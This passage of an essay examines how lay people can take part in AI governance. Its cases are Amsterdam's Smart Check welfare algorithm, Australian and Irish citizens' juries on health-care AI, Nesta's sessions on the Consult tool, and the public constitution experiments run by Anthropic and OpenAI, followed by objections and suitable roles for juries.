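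| Approach | Who takes part | What they receive | What they produce | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Anyone who looks | A public description of the AI system | Nothing, unless they complain | Nobody |
| Consultation | Volunteers, a survey sample or a standing advisory group | A proposal and some questions | Answers and comments | Nobody, unless the office promises to |
| Deliberation | Twenty to fifty people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population | Evidence, access to experts, several days and pay | Recommendations with reasons | The office, if it agreed to beforehand |
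| Shared decision | Claimants or other lay people with seats on a board | The same papers and votes as the officials | A joint decision | The office, which carries it out |
| Veto | A lay panel | Test results and time to question staff | Permission or refusal | The office, which can't proceed without permission |

A group's power depends mostly on the last column. Groves and colleagues list citizens' juries among the methods that give citizens real power, but a jury has very little power if the office can ignore its report.

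None of the cases below gave lay people a veto. The closest is probably Cambridge, Massachusetts, which Green uses as a model, but there the elected council gives approval.

### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam informed and consulted people about a system that resembles the one in the benefits office. Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) labelled applications for social assistance according to whether they needed further investigation. According to its entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, on Overheid.nl, the system learned from historical data and used 15 data points. In a pilot from April to July 2023, an employee checked each label. Anyone can read the entry, but it's a general description, so an applicant can't learn from it how the system labelled her.

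The city also consulted its Participation Council, a citizen council that deals with work, participation and income. *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024) reports that the council gave valuable input on the algorithm's design and use. The project's own account on the same site describes citizen participation as crucial during development, but also reports that the team found it hard to present the project clearly.

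The city still scrapped the system after a live pilot. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city had revised the algorithm after tests revealed bias, but that some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot. The Participation Council may well have improved the design, but it could hardly have found these biases through discussion, because finding them required comparing the results for many applicants.

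Elected politicians had the final say. Two parties on the city council asked for an extra session on how Smart Check worked and how the pilot had gone. Councillors heard a presentation, asked questions about bias, and later agreed with the responsible alderman's decision to stop. This is mildly encouraging for Green's proposal, because it shows that councillors can demand the technical explanation they need. But they were agreeing to end a system the alderman had already given up on, and it would be harder to refuse one that officials want to keep.

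### Two juries on AI in health care

Citizens' juries give people much more time to learn about a subject. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) asked 30 Australians when, if ever, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The Sortition Foundation, a recruitment organisation, posted invitations to 6,000 random households, and only 109 eligible people (1.8%) replied. An algorithm then picked a group from these people that resembled the population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. People who worked in AI or in clinical jobs couldn't take part.

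Each juror received A$1,015. Over 15 days in March 2023, the jurors watched talks by four experts online and sent in questions. They then met for three days in Sydney, drafted recommendations in small groups, and kept those that at least 24 jurors supported.

The jurors made 15 recommendations, starting with a charter for AI in health care and an independent body to govern it. They also wanted ongoing evaluation, training for clinicians and protection of patients' choices. All but two recommendations were unanimous. One juror, who had no professional background in the subject, objected to making diverse training data mandatory because specialised data might serve patients from minority groups better.

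The Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry (IPPOSI) organised a jury of 24 people that met from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations. According to RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare*, the jurors supported the early use of low-risk tools that humans monitor. They wanted patients to have a right to know when AI is involved in their care and, where feasible, to choose care without it. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* adds that they called for a statutory regulator with the power to impose penalties, and a separate commissioner to handle complaints. All 25 recommendations were based on the belief that AI "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them".

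The Irish jurors' principle doesn't settle whether they would have accepted the approach in the Swedish breast screening trial, where AI worked alongside radiologists but also replaced most of the second readings. A jury can make a choice this specific, as the English juries did in 2019 when they chose between accuracy and explanation for stroke patients. The Australian jury, by contrast, considered evidence and four case studies on screening and diagnosis, but many of its recommendations covered health care AI in general.

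Neither jury could put its recommendations into effect. University researchers convened the Australian jury, and the Irish jurors sent an open letter to two ministers, who didn't have to act on it.

Even a clear promise to act on the public's proposals may not ensure that a government adopts them in full. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lottery met for seven sessions and produced 149 proposals. The French president had promised that the proposals would go "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into force. The government's 2021 climate law drew on them but weakened several important ones.

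### A tool that sorts consultation responses

In 2025 Nesta asked members of the public about a single AI tool while its developers could still change it. A team inside the UK government built the tool, Consult, which sorts responses to government consultations into themes for officials to review. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes 18 sessions with 144 people, recruited by an agency to broadly reflect the UK population. Each session lasted about three and a half hours. Participants watched videos about AI and the tool, discussed its benefits and risks, and voted. They received £70 for taking part online or £90 for coming in person.

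By the end, 60% of participants felt positive about the use of Consult and 18% felt negative. But only 42% were comfortable with its level of risk, and 34% were not. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight. They suggested that people should check a larger share of responses when the topic is sensitive or local.

The developers published a reply in which they accepted the recommendations, said they were already testing alternatives to the OpenAI model that had worried participants, and described plans to focus human review where the risks were greatest. Nesta also requires a new assessment if the developers remove human approval of the themes or make certain other major changes. Ideally, an office that wanted to drop its caseworkers' check two years after a jury had approved the system would face the same requirement.

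Consult's developers, Nesta's staff and an AI expert reviewed the video scripts for accuracy and balance, so the developers had some influence over what participants heard about their product. Consult also doesn't make decisions about individuals, and people who accept AI that sorts comments on a planning policy may feel differently about AI that recommends refusing someone's benefits.

Participants' trust in public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% during the sessions. Nesta's Kathy Peach argues in *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* that fear can turn into more pragmatic criticism when people learn about a specific tool. That seems plausible, since participants worried much less about Consult than about AI in general. But a rise in trust is only good if the public bodies deserve it, which the sessions couldn't measure.

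Others want a permanent body. In March 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. They sat at 13 tables, and each table wrote nine proposals. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) reports that several tables independently called for a standing citizens' assembly on AI. A standing assembly could check whether anybody had acted on its earlier recommendations, which a jury that disbands after 18 days can't do.

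The event is weak evidence that the public wants such an assembly, because most participants came from organisations with an interest in the subject. The university also organised the event, wrote the recommendations and proposed itself as the assembly's institutional partner. The assembly may still be a good idea, but a government that adopted it should probably choose the partner through open competition.

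### When AI companies ask the public

AI companies decide how their systems behave long before a benefits office buys one. For *Going public*, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees liked the idea of public participation but described very little of it. It was expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and companies had little reason to publish what they learned. It was also hard to ask people about a model that customers might use for almost anything. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants gained no power over decisions. Most interviewees were already interested in participation, so the average company may have been doing even less.

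Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a much larger experiment. They asked 1,002 US adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant.

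To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used software that sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares to get a score. Suppose one group has 700 people, 90% of whom agree with a statement, and the other has 300, 30% of whom agree. Overall, 72% agree, but the score is only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement would reach if 85% of each group agreed with it.

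*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The rules partly answer this, because a statement could get in only if at least 72% of each group supported it. But the method protects only minorities that vote differently enough to form their own group. Wheelchair users spread evenly across both groups could all oppose a statement without keeping it out. A high cut-off also drops the questions that divide people, which are often the ones that most need an answer.

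Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes, and did about as well in language and maths.

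The researchers still made many choices. They wrote the first 21 statements, excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and set the cut-off so that the new constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. They also removed the suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, because the model couldn't do so. A current AI agent with email access could, so the suggestion would now need debate.

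In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution. Abiri (2026), a law professor, complains in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the document neither mentions the experiment nor incorporates its lessons. He argues that publishing principles makes a company transparent but doesn't give it democratic authority. The experiment had shown that a company can train a model on principles from the public, but it left Anthropic free to decide whether to do so again.

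OpenAI also consulted the public for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of sensitive prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. The model's earlier training on human preference data may have raised this figure. OpenAI then changed some rules where people disagreed, and postponed or rejected other changes after an internal review. It acknowledged that it hadn't shown participants the final proposals, and that a largely automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. It has since said it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

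In both experiments, the company set the task, interpreted the answers and decided what to do with them. Some campaigners want to take those powers away from companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Companies could not choose the questions for an independent assembly, but the assembly would still need governments or companies to carry out its conclusions.

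### What the public can add

One argument for participation is that people who live with a system know about harms that its designers don't. A claimant whose letters have gone missing may ask what happens to scanned documents, while an engineer may assume that they arrive. In Nesta's sessions, people asked whether Consult would understand slang and sarcasm, and whether using it would change how many people respond to consultations and who they are. A test of the tool's accuracy wouldn't reveal such a change, because it would cover only the responses that arrived.

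This argument supports involving the people affected, who may be missing from a group that resembles the whole population. If 3% of adults have recently claimed unemployment benefit, a randomly chosen jury of 24 has about a 48% chance of including none of them. The benefits office should therefore reserve some seats for claimants or consult them separately.

A second argument is that many decisions about AI depend on values as well as facts. Suppose the office can choose between two settings for its system. After the caseworkers' check, the first leaves 30 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful awards in every 1,000 claims, and the second leaves 15 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful awards. The first produces fewer errors in total, 40 instead of 65, but the second is better if a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful award. Statisticians can estimate the error counts,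 but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much worse it is to leave someone without rent money than to overpay someone else.

People affected by a decision may also accept it more readily if people like them helped to make it. Ter-Minassian cites experimental evidence that inclusive consultation can make regulation seem more legitimate. This is a benefit, but it also calls for caution, because an organisation could consult people to appear legitimate without giving them any influence.

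### The objections

The most obvious objection is that lay people don't know enough. Ter-Minassian sets out the case for leaving AI to experts: a vote can't establish a scientific truth, public debate swings between exaggerated fears and exaggerated hopes, and AI develops faster than people can deliberate. These are good reasons not to ask a jury whether a system is 98% accurate, but weaker reasons not to ask whether 98% is accurate enough for refusing benefits, once someone has explained to the jury what happens to people when the system is wrong.

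Opposition to AI doesn't always come from a lack of understanding. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) cites a British survey in which people with degrees, and people who felt better informed, were less likely to see benefits in facial recognition or in AI that assesses eligibility.

Whoever picks the experts who inform a jury can influence the result. Some members of the French climate convention felt that experts were steering them. The benefits office could let the supplier and a claimants' organisation each choose a witness, which would at least make the bias easier to see.

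Speed is less of a problem than it first appears. Nesta completed all 18 sessions in under three weeks. A judgement about how bad wrongful refusals are should also hold for several versions of the software, though a judgement that a particular version is safe enough may not.

A more serious weakness is that small groups may not represent the public. When fewer than 2% of people accept an invitation, those who do are probably unusually civic-minded or interested in the topic, as Carter and colleagues acknowledge. Matching the group to the population by age and education doesn't correct for that. Small groups can also differ from the public by chance. Even with perfect random selection, if 14 of 24 jurors favour a proposal, the share of the public that would favour it after the same process could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The two English juries disagreed about recruitment even though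 they considered the same evidence.

Carter and colleagues reply that members of juries larger than the usual 20 to 50 people contribute less and form blocs. A jury's reasons may be useful even when its vote is close. An office could run two juries and treat only their shared conclusions as firm, or survey a larger group about a jury's main proposal.

Paying the Australian jurors cost about A$30,000, before travel, accommodation, recruitment and staff. Nesta would have paid its participants about £11,500 if every session had the same number of people. The invented benefits office would spend $300,000 a year on review if it reviewed 1,000 claims a month at $25 each. It could afford a jury every few years, but a small council couldn't afford one for every piece of software it buys.

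Organisations can also use public participation to deflect criticism. Groves and colleagues discuss "participation washing", an idea they take from Sloane and co-authors, who warn that a company can claim to value marginalised people's expertise while treating their contributions as unrecognised labour. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees described how a company might reassure itself: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." A benefits office could likewise consult a panel of claimants, then point to the panel when the system wrongly refuses people. The panel would then be in a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures it had little power to prevent, as a hurried caseworker can be.

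The best protection is for the office to make commitments before the panel meets. It could state which decisions are still open, agree to pay panel members properly, and promise a written answer to each recommendation within three months, with reasons for any it rejects. If the office has already signed a five-year contract for a system, it should not ask the panel whether to buy it.

Voters don't elect a citizens' jury and can't remove one that makes a bad decision. This is a strong argument against giving a jury the final decision on public spending or legal rights. The argument is much weaker against a jury that advises an elected council, since councillors remain responsible for the decision and have little time to study each system themselves.

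### Which jobs suit lay people?

A jury could suitably consider whether a benefits office should use an AI system at all, as long as the office has already tested the system and can still decide not to use it. The jurors would need to know how many errors caseworkers make without the system, how many remain when caseworkers check its recommendations, and who is harmed by those errors. Without this information, they could only give their opinion of the general idea of using AI in a benefits office.

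Lay people can also judge which errors are worst. In the example of the two settings, jurors could hear from someone who lost a home after a wrongful refusal and someone who had to repay an award made by mistake. They could then say how many wrongful awards they would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. If they settled on five, the second setting would be better. The office could use the same figure to decide which claims go to a caseworker.

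Claimants are particularly well placed to suggest what auditors should examine. An auditor might check whether the summaries state wages correctly, since that is easy to measure. A claimant who once had trouble with medical evidence might ask how often the summaries leave out doctors' letters. The auditor would still have to draw the sample and calculate the rate, and could then report the result to the claimants.

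Checking individual outputs is a bad use of lay people's time. They don't know the rules on good cause, and the warehouse worker may not want strangers to read his medical letter. Twelve people spending half an hour each on his file would use six hours on a claim that one trained caseworker could decide in thirty minutes. Criminal juries decide individual cases, but a judge explains the law to them and lawyers for each side present the evidence, which the office couldn't provide for 1,000 claims a month.

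The exception is the claimant himself, who can check the list of evidence in his own file.
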